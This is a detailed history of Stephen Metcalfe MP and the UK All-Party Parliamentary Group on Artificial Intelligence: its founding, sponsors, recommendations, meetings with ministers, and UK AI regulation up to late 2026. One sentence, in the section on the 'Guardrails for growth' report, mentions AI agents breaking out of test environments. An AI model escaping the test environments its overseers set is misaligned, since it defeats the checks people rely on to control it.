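# Stephen Metcalfe and the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2024

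## How the group was founded, run and paid for

Stephen Metcalfe was the Conservative MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, in Essex, from 2010 to 2024. In January 2017 he and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), where MPs and peers hear from companies, academics and policy bodies about AI. Metcalfe co-chaired the group until he left Parliament.

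Metcalfe never held a ministerial post. He specialised in science, mainly through the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 ("the science committee" from here on). According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for Metcalfe, he was a member from July 2010 to March 2015, chair from October 2016 to May 2017, and a member again from September 2017 to November 2019 and from 25 October 2022 until Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024. He stood for re-election that July and lost. His time as chair overlapped with the founding of APPG AI, so for a few months he led both the formal science committee and the informal AI group. In 2023 he also chaired the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which is an all-party group despite its name, according to the first page of its *Annual Report for 2023* (2024).

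### What an all-party group can do

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with a shared interest in a subject or a country. It cannot legislate, summon witnesses or bind the government. The Committee on Standards, the MPs who oversee the rules, wrote in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* that these groups "are not official parliamentary bodies". mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) counted 722 of them in March 2024, more than the number of MPs.

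Unlike an APPG, a select committee consists only of MPs, its powers are set out in the standing orders of the House, and the government is expected to reply to its reports. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because APPGs also hold "evidence" sessions and publish reports on what they hear. UK Parliament's *Publication of sixth report APPGs*, a notice about an earlier inquiry into the groups, listed this confusion among the concerns behind the inquiry.

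An APPG has no official authority and ceases to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election, as King's College London explains in its guide for researchers, *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. APPG AI (2023) nevertheless described itself in its 2023–24 programme as "the permanent authoritative voice within UK Parliament" on AI.

### Founding and officers

The records give three different dates for the group's beginning. Big Innovation Centre, the company that runs the group's administration, says on its web page *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* that an extraordinary general meeting took place in 2016 and that the group launched in January 2017. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a copy of the group's entry in the official register, lists 29 March 2017 as the date the group was first registered and the date Metcalfe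 became an officer.

The dates are compatible, and January 2017 is the sensible date for the founding. In the same register entry, outside funding for the secretariat starts on 23 January 2017. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017) lists the first evidence meeting on 20 March and the second a week later, so the group was already at work when it entered the register. Seven other officers share Metcalfe's date of 29 March, and Parliament reissues the register about every six weeks, so the date is probably that of an edition of the register, not of anyone's election.

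The first officers came from both Houses and several parties. Besides the two co-chairs, APPG AI (2017) listed the MPs Chris Green (Conservative), Mark Hendrick (Labour) and Carol Monaghan (Scottish National Party). It also listed, from the Lords, the Conservatives Lord Holmes and Lord Willetts, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer, Lord Janvrin and Lord Broers from the crossbenches (where peers without a party sit), and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. A year later the group listed the bishop as treasurer, Green as secretary and the others as vice chairs. By September 2023 it had 17 officers.

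Some of them had other roles in AI policy. Viscount Camrose was briefly a vice chair in February 2023, and by the following year he was answering questions on AI regulation in the Lords as a minister. *Governance of AI* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the House of Commons science committee, lists Metcalfe, Monaghan and Dawn Butler, who became an APPG AI vice chair in January 2024, as committee members. These overlaps suggest a small circle of interested parliamentarians, but they don't show that the group steered either the minister or the committee.

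The group used the title "co-chair", but the register listed only Metcalfe as "Chair & Registered Contact", because peers may hold any office in an APPG except chair. Under the House of Commons guide to the rules, the registered chair is responsible for the group's compliance and for ensuring that any outside secretariat knows and follows the rules. In practice, the co-chairs presided at meetings and, with the other officers, handled contact with ministers.

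### The working year

The group ran on a fixed annual cycle of six evidence meetings and quarterly advisory board meetings. The advisory board, made up of people from supporting organisations, helped set strategy on topics and commented on the group's output. The officers and secretariat then published a programme with a theme and a few questions for each date. One question for the September 2023 meeting on education was whether tools such as ChatGPT had changed teaching and, if so, how.

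The secretariat found the speakers. Evidence meetings were usually held in the early evening and lasted ninety minutes, and a recording went online about two weeks later. The secretariat also wrote up each meeting as a "Parliamentary Brief", with an overview and the speakers' written evidence, and sent it to policymakers. Only the officers were supposed to approach ministers.

On 26 February 2024 Metcalfe chaired a session in a Commons committee room at which Saqib Bhatti, Minister for Technology and the Digital Economy, discussed the government's latest AI plans with the group's officers, members and advisers. The published record, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), carries a warning that it is a "creative transcript" and leaves some points out. The group's papers are edited accounts, so they are weaker evidence of exactly what Metcalfe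 or anyone else said than Hansard, the nearly verbatim official record of debates in Parliament.

For its first year the group reported 15 events: seven evidence meetings, four advisory board meetings, two dinners and two receptions. The ten publications it counted were seven reports on the evidence meetings, a think piece on trade, an essay by Clement-Jones and a submission to a Lords committee. It also reported 1,309 participants, 45 MPs and 7 members of the Lords. The participant figure is the total of RSVPs for each event, so it counts someone who replied to five invitations five times and includes people who replied but did not attend. The group did not explain what an MP had to do to be counted among the 45.

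### Who paid

Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank and company led by chief executive Birgitte Andersen, has been the group's secretariat from the start. In the 2023–24 programme, its duties were to run the group's events, organise its publications, manage relations with partners, and carry out "advocacy and outreach". The group received no money from the national budget and was funded by sponsorship and membership.

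The sponsors' money went to Big Innovation Centre, and Parallel Parliament lists no direct financial benefit to the group. The site's copy of the register entry names the sponsors for some years but gives no amounts.

| Year beginning | Organisations paying for the secretariat |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| January 2020 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
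| January 2021 and January 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 and January 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |

Every row includes Deloitte, PwC and either the law firm Olswang or CMS, which it merged with in 2017. King's College London's *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists EDF Energy as another early supporter. Most of these organisations had a commercial interest in AI because they sold AI systems, advised clients on them, or expected to use them.

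The group's list of sponsors does not match the register. In September 2023 the group thanked 13 supporters, including BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the state agency Innovate UK. Only six of the 13 were among that year's registered payers, and PwC was in the register but not on the group's list. Timing or support in kind might account for some of this.

The group's 13 supporters had one seat each on its advisory board, which had no other members. Through the board, they helped to choose the group's topics and had a regular, official way to request subjects. Parliamentarians ran the meetings, and the records don't show any sponsor dictating a finding.

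### Criticism and the new rules

Critics of APPGs in general worry about that kind of access. In its final proposals for reform, the Committee on Standards called APPGs valuable but saw a "significant risk of improper access and influence by commercial entities". CIPR, the professional body for public relations, quoted the passage with approval. Sky News found that outside organisations had given the groups more than £20 million since the 2019 election, with lobbying agencies among the biggest donors, according to IFC Review's *UK informal groups of MPs given £20m from external organisations since 2019*. In a field close to APPG AI's, openDemocracy reported that a defence AI company paid more than £69,000 towards a new group on technology and national security.

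No published criticism of APPG AI itself has come to light. The nearest thing is a complaint about its secretariat, Big Innovation Centre. In August 2020 a journalist suggested to the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, who oversees the register of paid lobbyists, that the company was lobbying for APPGs without registering. *Summary of Investigation* (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, 2020) records two formal notices demanding information and then a clearance. The clearance relied on the company's assurances that it had never communicated with a minister on behalf of the AI group or the blockchain group it also served, and that its work for them was only "back-office administration".

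The registrar opened a second inquiry in 2023, after a Guardian article about one of the blockchain group's events. Big Innovation Centre left several letters unanswered. The registrar cleared the company again, relying as before on what it told him (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, *Summary of investigation*, 2023).

Both decisions addressed only whether the company had communicated with a minister or a top official on behalf of a paying client, which is what the lobbying law covers. The registrar found no sign that it had. The law does not cover whether sponsors can shape what a group discusses. The phrase "back-office administration" also understates the job, which by the group's own account included advocacy. Big Innovation Centre's *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* says the company has always followed the guidelines on lobbying and transparency.

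The defence of outside support is mostly practical. APPG AI had no public budget, so without sponsors it would have had to find someone else to pay for its events, recordings and reports, or go without them. Stricter rules also have drawbacks. When the Commons debated them on 19 July 2023, the Conservative MP Tim Loughton predicted that they would deter groups, partly for bad reasons. Sir Peter Bottomley, an APPG AI vice chair, invited the minister to read pages 55 to 74 of the new guide and see how long it took, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the Hansard report, *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate* (2023).

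The new rules were in force by 31 March 2024. They banned money from foreign governments and required more financial reporting, at least 20 members and exactly four officers. mySociety found that the number of groups fell from 722 to 444 within weeks. This supports Loughton's prediction, but it is little evidence of whether groups can operate without corporate money, which the rules still allowed. APPG AI had cut its officers to four by January 2024 and kept the same seven registered payers as the year before.

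### The government's AI policy, 2022–24

In Metcalfe's last two years in Parliament, the government made its first full attempt at a policy on regulating AI. In a policy paper of July 2022, it proposed to leave the job to existing regulators, each in its own sector. The AI White Paper of March 2023 gave those regulators five common principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The government planned no new AI law at first.

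On 1 and 2 November 2023, the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024, with £10 million to help regulators prepare. The approach stayed loose: when asked which regulators the response meant, Camrose said that it had not referred to specific ones and that the government encouraged all of them to consider the principles (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

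### After Metcalfe

The dissolution of Parliament on 30 May 2024 ended every APPG, and the group had to form again in the new Parliament. By October 2024 the Labour MP Allison Gardner had replaced Metcalfe alongside Clement-Jones, according to the group's 2024–25 brochure (APPG AI, 2024).

Both were still co-chairs in June 2026, the date of APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Butler and the Conservative peer Lord Ranger were vice chairs, bringing the group to the permitted four officers, and two more peers were honorary vice chairs. Big Innovation Centre was still the secretariat. The advisory board now included Meta, Santander and two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. The 2026 programme included sessions on "AI growth zones", Britain's dependence on American technology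 companies and, jointly with the APPG on fusion energy, how to power data centres.

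## What the group asked the government to do about AI

APPG AI set out its main demands at the end of its first year. In its Findings of December 2017, APPG AI made a single "key recommendation": the government should appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy across government. The minister would have five objectives:

1. Bring forward a roadmap to turn AI from a "Grand Challenge", one of four priorities in the government's Industrial Strategy, into something of practical economic and social use.
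2. Steer and coordinate six new bodies, among them a Government Office for AI, an industry-led AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.
3. Champion the use of AI in government and across the country.
4. Keep public faith in the technology high.
5. Keep the UK globally competitive in it.

The minister's job would cover six policy areas: data, infrastructure, skills, innovation and entrepreneurship, trade, and accountability. Most of this is industrial policy. The minister was to promote AI and reassure the public about it, and none of the five objectives involved restraining harmful AI systems.

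The group mainly wanted investment, training and help for business in four of the six areas. It asked for 5G and full-fibre broadband in every region, with a target date such as 2025 for basic AI-ready infrastructure. It also wanted AI lessons at every level of education, incentives for small firms to adopt AI, and a specialised trade body to promote exports. Its proposals for regulation were in the other two areas, accountability and data.

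### Accountability and data in the 2017 Findings

Organisations were already using algorithms in decisions about healthcare, education, employment, security and finance. The group worried that nobody could follow how most of these algorithms reached their results, which was especially dangerous if their data was flawed or biased. It proposed remedies ranging from something close to a legal duty to mild encouragement.

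| Demand | Force | Body the group relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Make organisations accountable for decisions made by the algorithms they use | Worded as a duty, but with no law, penalty or enforcer | None |
| Set a standard for keeping clear records of decision-making processes and models | A standard, with no word on whether it would be compulsory | None |
| Audit companies' decisions | A "watchdog" function, with no stated powers | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had already announced |
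| Encourage ethics boards inside companies | Incentive | None |
| Encourage industry-led international collaboration, and convene a forum on global AI governance | Incentive for the collaboration; no stated basis for the forum | Partnership on AI, an existing industry-led body, as a model |
| Write a National Data Charter on how organisations may use and reuse data | A policy document, with no word on legal force | Intellectual Property Office, an existing agency |

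The group did not specify a legal duty in any of these demands. The first comes closest, but a government could have met it with a new statute, a code of practice or a reminder that existing law applied. It is therefore hard to tell whether anyone met it.

The group leaned towards loosening controls on data. It argued that data governance and AI governance belonged together, since AI both depends on data and produces it. But the charter was meant to move data protection towards a policy that "opens and releases data", with incentives for responsible use. The group wanted public bodies to have access to private companies' data, as companies already had to public data. It relied on "data trusts", which did not yet exist, to build public trust. The same document also asked for tighter control over algorithmic decisions, which is compatible with sharing data more freely only if the accountability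 measures are strong enough to have some effect.

The idea for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came from outside the group. The government announced the centre in the Autumn Budget of November 2017, well after others had proposed something similar. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, traces the proposal to May 2016, when its director, Huw Price, recommended a standing body on data and AI to the science committee. The committee then called for a standing commission on AI. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy asked for an independent body to oversee data governance. The Budget had described the new centre as an advisory body, and APPG AI wanted it to audit companies as well.

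### The May 2023 meeting on industrial strategy

The group returned to these questions on 15 May 2023, less than two months after the AI White Paper, to discuss what an industrial strategy for AI should contain. Both co-chairs presided. Jeremy Silver, who ran the technology centre Digital Catapult, said ChatGPT had come up in every conversation he had been in for three months. The record of the meeting, APPG AI's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains a survey, a minister's speech, statements by five speakers and seven recommendations by the secretariat, which carry very different weight.

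The survey went out beforehand on the group's online platform. To lead the world in AI adoption, 57% of respondents said the government should put policies and regulations first, while 19% chose private investment, 14% collaboration and 10% research. The secretariat read this as support for a strong regulatory framework, though "policies and regulations" covers much besides new law. The secretariat did not publish the number of respondents, but every percentage in the survey is consistent with 21, so the majority may have been 12 people.

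Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, rejected the description of the White Paper as light-touch. He called the approach "context specific" and said the government did not want to hurry into arrangements it might regret.

Two speakers disagreed about how much law to add. Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, supported the White Paper's five principles but wanted a statutory footing for them, which she said would "give teeth to the UK approach" without hurting innovation. She also had a commercial reason, because companies like hers were building on other firms' models and bore the risk if a model failed. She wanted standards that applied to the suppliers of those models.

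Vivienne Artz, who chaired the data committee of the International Regulatory Strategy Group, a City of London lobby group, thought that "we don't need many more rules". In her view, many of the problems people blamed on AI were failures to obey existing laws, such as copyright law. She thought new kinds of risk might need new answers, but that adding principles and cross-sector oversight to each regulator's own rules would shut out small firms. She preferred international standards and doubted that Britain could enforce its own rules abroad.

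The other speakers had different priorities. Baroness Shields, chief executive of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, wanted governments to agree a common regulatory framework and feared that Britain was falling behind in that debate. Silver wanted more help for traditional industries, which fewer than 5% of Britain's early-stage AI companies served. Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company CENTURY Tech, asked for regional innovation hubs and complained that grant writers took about a third of the public money small firms won.

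The secretariat's seven recommendations leave out this disagreement, so Webster and Artz could probably both have accepted them. The first, a common regulatory framework for AI, closely follows Shields's wording but drops her point that governments should build it together. Webster's proposal for a statutory footing is not among the seven, although it appears in the secretariat's summary of her evidence. Artz's plea for few new rules appears in neither the recommendations nor the summary. The brief records no vote or agreement on the list by the group's officers or members, so the list is safest read as the secretariat's interpretation of the evening.

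### The February 2024 forum with the minister

Nine months later, at a forum Metcalfe chaired on 26 February 2024, the group put the question of new law directly to Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, who defended the government's response to the White Paper consultation. The published account, labelled a "creative transcript", is a fair guide to who argued what but is unreliable for exact words. APPG AI printed "instant reporting" where Webster evidently meant "incident reporting", and quoted Bhatti as describing himself as Secretary of State, two ranks above his actual post.

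Bhatti said that the most capable systems would eventually need legislation, but that introducing it immediately would risk derailing innovation. In the meantime, regulators had until the end of April to publish their plans for AI, and the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023, was testing models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what the eventual regime would look like. Bhatti gave no details, but warned that the government would not "stand idly by" if developers stopped taking part in the voluntary process.

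Several outside speakers wanted the government to act faster. Webster asked it to make the commitments from the Bletchley summit mandatory "sooner rather than later" and to require companies in all sectors to report AI incidents. She said that suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled with even basic questions about their own systems, and that smaller customers would find it harder still to get answers. David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London, objected that the White Paper treated all its principles alike. He wanted strict transparency and accountability requirements for organisations but more freedom for technical work, which is close to what the group had asked for in 2017. Bhatti answered that he could not put one principle ahead of another.

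Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep pace with the private sector, and wanted the government to lead by using AI in public services. Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution said that people were working on international standards without waiting for regulation.

All six of these outside speakers, counting an EY lawyer who asked about product liability, sat on the group's advisory board. Many of their organisations helped to support the group, including BT, which argued for stricter rules, at least for the companies that sell AI to it.

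The forum ended without agreed recommendations, but it is the best evidence of what Metcalfe's chairmanship could achieve. Bhatti told the meeting that he had seen Metcalfe and volunteered to come. Metcalfe and the group could get a minister to spend an evening with critics of his policy, though the printed record shows no change in that policy.

### The co-chairs on new AI law

Lord Clement-Jones used the forum to press for binding rules. He welcomed "signs of movement" in the government's response and shared Bhatti's enthusiasm for technical standards. But he asked how standards for testing, risk management and audit could be widely adopted "unless you mandate them in some shape or form", and how regulators could hold companies to account without enforcement powers. Bhatti acknowledged that they might not agree.

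Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords select committee on AI and advised the Council of Europe's committee on AI, according to Abbey's, a bookseller that stocks his book on AI governance, *Living with the Algorithm*. In September 2024, after Metcalfe had left Parliament, Clement-Jones introduced a private member's bill that would require public authorities to assess the impact of algorithmic systems before using them for decisions about people. The group had wanted traceable decisions in 2017, and the bill would make part of that a legal duty, though only for the public sector.

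Metcalfe told Bhatti he was worried that the public did not realise how quickly AI was changing what they saw, particularly before an election. He said people with malicious aims might ignore regulations even if the government introduced them, and asked whether "some kind of body" was needed to check that information was what it appeared to be. Bhatti replied that social media companies did not need to wait for legislation before acting, and that public education was necessary.

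The two questions are compatible. Clement-Jones was thinking of companies that would obey a binding rule but might neglect a voluntary one, while Metcalfe was thinking of people who would obey neither. Metcalfe neither supported nor opposed a general AI law in this exchange. The group's Findings list both men as co-chairs, but that is no reason to attribute Clement-Jones's later arguments to Metcalfe.

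### What became of the minister, the centre and the audits

The group got a minister for AI more than five years after asking for one. Camrose told the May 2023 meeting that the UK had "never had one of those before". Unlike the minister the group had proposed, he was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not the Cabinet Office, and was also responsible for intellectual property and geospatial data.

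The appointment matched an early request by the group, but only the timing supports a claim of influence. Camrose had briefly been one of the group's vice chairs shortly before he took the post, but in his published remarks to the group he did not credit it with the idea. Others had also called for a minister for AI, including Lakhani, who reminded the meeting that she had done so in a newspaper column in 2019.

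A closer parallel to the coordinating role the group had in mind came in late 2026, nearly nine years after the Findings. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never became the watchdog the group wanted. The UK government's 2018 announcement *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence* describes the centre's job as advising government and working with existing regulators, and doesn't mention auditing companies. The announcement also named the chair of the AI Council. In it, the computer scientist Wendy Hall welcomed the government's adoption of a key recommendation from her review of the AI industry, published two months before the group's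 Findings. In February 2024 the centre, by then part of DSIT, became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

Other government measures covered parts of the group's auditing and record-keeping agenda. At the 2024 forum Bhatti spoke about the Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. These descriptions resemble the standard records the group asked for in 2017, but the group had wanted them from organisations in general. The AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, examines companies' models, but only with their consent.

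The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It listed ten gaps in the UK's safety framework, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and adequate liability and redress. APPG AI had asked for audits and accountability in 2017, and Webster had asked for incident reporting in 2024. The risks had changed a great deal since 2017, from opaque decisions about loans and jobs to AI agents breaking out of test environments, but the UK still had no general way to make a developer submit to an outside check.

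### Where AI law stood at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, the UK has no general AI law, and the government has given no timetable for one. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in office it kept much of the Conservative approach. According to Parallel Parliament, technology minister Feryal Clark said in July 2025 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

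MPs kept asking about the missing bill. During Commons questions on 20 May 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where it was. Labour's Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not answer the question about the bill. He pointed to existing rules and to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content.

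Committees with formal powers then put pressure on the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), published in September, called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and for a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, were both on APPG AI's membership list at the time of the February 2024 forum. Two of the group's former members therefore led the parliamentary push for a law. It is unclear whether anything they heard at the group persuaded them, and both could have learned about AI elsewhere by 2026.

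The government did move towards compulsion in cybersecurity. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. It could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith objected to how little time Parliament had to examine such broad powers, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU.

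The government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, again stressed the role of existing regulators. The Commons considered Lords amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later Burnham conceded to the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs that the bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. He wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, and hoped to secure them through a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027.

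On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it regulated alone. Artz had made a similar point about jurisdiction to APPG AI in 2023. Byrne's committee also accepted that most of these developers are beyond Britain's legal reach, but still recommended domestic legislation and an international convention.

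## His articles and his questions in the Commons chamber

Stephen Metcalfe set out his views on AI in four short articles written between about 2018 and 2022. He was hopeful about the technology in all of them and did not ask for a specific new law in any. In *Driving Science & Technology*, on his website, he explains that he and Lord Clement-Jones founded APPG AI because they wanted parliamentarians to focus more on "the opportunities and risks of AI for our society and economy". He wrote much more about the opportunities than the risks in these articles.

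### Preparing people for AI

He wrote the first two for The House, a magazine about Parliament. The earlier one, *The UK must be prepared for the impact of AI*, is about work. The online copy doesn't show its original date, and the website prints the current date at the top of its pages, so the article can look as if it came out in 2025. PoliticsHome lists it between his 2018 piece on engineering careers and the education article of July 2019, so he probably wrote it in 2018 or the first half of 2019.

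Metcalfe described two schools of thought about AI's effect on jobs. Pessimists feared mass unemployment, and some of them expected half of existing jobs to vanish by 2050. Optimists thought AI would create new industries and free people to do things that machines do badly, such as caring for one another. He believed the truth lay "somewhere between the two" but gave no estimate of his own.

He was more certain about what to do. He argued that citizens needed to know what was coming and have the skills to adapt, and that the country had to support them in finding new ways to be productive. He did not say who should provide the retraining or pay for it. He also appealed to national competition, arguing that if Britain got this wrong, people would ask why it had not prepared when other countries had.

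Metcalfe applied the same idea to schools in his second article, *We must reshape the national education system to accommodate AI skills*. The House published it on 15 July 2019, four months after APPG AI held an evidence meeting on education. By then, he wrote, he had heard from more than 140 experts through the group. His most useful point was that pupils did not all need to become good coders, just as drivers do not all need to be mechanics, but that everyone needed a sense of what AI systems can do and, above all, what they cannot do.

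He also wanted schools to use AI. He thought it could help with five problems: teachers' workload, one-size-fits-all teaching, how schools assess pupils, education systems not sharing insights, and low social mobility combined with uneven provision. He cited no trial or school results for any of these. He also worried that only wealthier people might have access to AI, which would worsen social mobility and make provision more uneven. He wanted people to "work together" on such risks, and concluded that the benefits would "far outweigh the downsides". He told policymakers to steer the education system towards AI but proposed no change to the curriculum, although APPG AI had asked in 2017 for AI lessons at every level.

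In *Why we need to get AI right from the start*, published in the New Statesman on 9 September 2020, Metcalfe argued that AI had helped people keep up a fairly normal life through lockdown. He praised its part in medical research and mentioned the Covid Symptom Study, an app-based project that Tim Spector of King's College London had presented to APPG AI. But he wrote that the sudden move to online lessons had exposed inequalities, because how well children coped depended on their equipment, whether they had a suitable place to work, and whether their parents understood the software. He concluded that education about AI had to reach every citizen.

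Online retailers' prediction systems had been trained on customers' behaviour before the pandemic, and they failed when people suddenly wanted different things. Metcalfe took this as proof that AI needs a "human-in-the-loop". The phrase usually refers to a person who checks or approves a system's decisions, but he used it for the experts who notice that a system's data is out of date and fix it. He worried that businesses did not employ enough of these experts, and he pointed to a government programme that was training more AI and data specialists.

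The magazine introduced the article with a call for "progressive policymaking", but Metcalfe did not name a policy he wanted to change. He ended by calling in general terms for international and interdisciplinary collaboration on the "fair and safe deployment" of AI.

### How far he went on regulation

These first three articles all discuss skills and public understanding. Britain's standing in the world is a less consistent theme. The article on work ends with it, the next two hardly mention it, and the fourth is mostly about it and does not mention skills.

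The fourth article, Metcalfe's *Parliamentary Tech Champion*, appeared in September 2022 on the website of Nash Squared, a technology and recruitment company that invited a different parliamentarian to write each month. It gives his clearest published opinion on regulation. He welcomed the government's policy paper of that July, which left AI to existing regulators. He was encouraged by its "pro-innovation" title and its aim of making Britain the best place in the world to start an AI company. He thought both emphasised the importance of "not interfering too much with innovation".

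He praised the policy but did not ask for any rules or discuss how it would work, for example whether existing regulators had the staff or powers to do what the government expected of them. His sentences on the economic and social benefits of AI closely follow a passage in the 2019 education article. In 2019 he went straight on to list risks, including data misuse, manipulation and algorithmic bias, but in 2022 he left them out. The 2022 piece is only a few paragraphs long, which may explain some of these omissions.

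Metcalfe did not object to regulation as such. At a round table on automation and work, held after Matt Warman left his post as digital infrastructure minister in September 2021, he said that the UK was "very well placed to lead on AI regulation" at home, in Europe and globally. At the same event, Carol Monaghan, a vice chair of APPG AI, warned that the government lacked expertise in how machine learning systems work, according to the New Statesman's *AI and automation*. Both could be right, but a country would struggle to lead on regulation for long without that expertise.

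He spoke most strongly about oversight two months after the Nash Squared article. On 1 November 2022 he chaired a panel on transparency at the UK Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of government, business, academia and civil society. The organisers' summary, UK IGF's *UK Internet Governance Forum Report 2022* (2022), records him calling data "the fuel for the fourth industrial revolution" and asking whether enough people knew that organisations were collecting their data, and how and why. He said that misuse of data could create bias, intended or not, and urged "greater scrutiny".

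Two of his panellists were more specific about what that might involve. Bridget Boakye of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said that users should not be solely responsible for working out what happens to their data. She wanted an "assurance ecosystem" in which organisations that collect data would also have to meet standards for using it. Evert Haasdijk, an AI specialist at Deloitte, wanted organisations to explain why they had automated a decision and what people could do about errors.

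Metcalfe's website, Stephen Metcalfe MP, quotes him as saying after the event that "we have to take control" of AI to make its use transparent and accountable. He did not say who should take control, or whether they would need new legal powers. Existing regulators could provide greater scrutiny, so it is compatible with the light regulation he had welcomed in September. But scrutiny would require more than goodwill if a company refused to explain its system, and he did not address that case.

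Metcalfe came closest to the debate about the most advanced AI on 2 May 2023, when he reported on a visit he and the science committee had made to the University of Surrey. The item mentioned the open letter, signed by Elon Musk, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI that could surpass human intelligence. Metcalfe took no position on the pause, but said in his own statement that AI could change society in ways ranging from "domination and replacement to enhancement and augmentation", and agreed with the university that AI had to enhance human life.

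### AI in the benefits system

In November 2023, within two weeks of the Bletchley summit, Metcalfe asked two ministers about AI in the Commons chamber. At question time, an MP who has tabled a question can ask one follow-up, known as a supplementary, after the minister answers. This is a good way to get a minister on the record, but a single follow-up makes it hard to pursue a vague answer.

On 13 November he asked Mel Stride, the Work and Pensions Secretary, what assessment he had made of AI's potential impact on the welfare system. Metcalfe had noted in his article on work that algorithms already played a part in assessing benefit applications. Stride replied that his department had several AI projects to improve its performance, efficiency and service. He assured Metcalfe that "we never replace a human" in judgments on a claim or an appeal, but did not give the assessment Metcalfe had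 asked for.

In his supplementary question, Metcalfe asked what Stride thought of using AI against fraud and how the department would make sure that "appropriate safety measures" were in place. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Stride said that there was always human intervention "when it is appropriate". He then said that fraud and error across the benefit system had fallen by about 10% in a year, and that machine learning and data analytics had driven much of the fall.

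The second assurance is weaker than the first, because it lets the department decide when a human is appropriate. The difference matters most in fraud detection, where software can pick out a claimant for investigation long before anybody judges the claim. The promise about claims and appeals does not obviously cover that step. Stride did not explain how the department checked whether its software singled out some groups unfairly, or how claimants could find out that it had flagged them. He also gave no figure for how much of the 10% was due to machine learning.

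In a Commons debate on AI that June, the Conservative MP Jo Gideon had described how the Dutch tax authorities used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. Its mistakes ruined innocent families, and the state took thousands of children into custody. When the victims challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. A human official in the process would have been little help to those families if that official could not see why the software had flagged them. Metcalfe had asked Stride the right question about safeguards, but he had no second supplementary question to seek a fuller answer.

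### Misleading content and public awareness

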